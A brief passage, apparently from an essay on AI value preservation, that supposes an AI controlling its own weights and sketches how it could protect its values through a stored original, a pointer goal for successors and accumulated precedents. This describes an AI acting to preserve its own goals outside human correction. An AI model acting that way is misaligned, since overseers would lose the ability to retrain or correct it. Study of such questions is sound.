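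If an AI does control its own weights, this alternative seriously weakens the claim that it must convert its values before it can protect them. It could start with a stored original, a pointer goal for its successors and a growing list of precedents. It would have a strong reason to go further only if its judges kept disagreeing about important cases, or if the world had changed so much that the original could no longer understand what it was asked.
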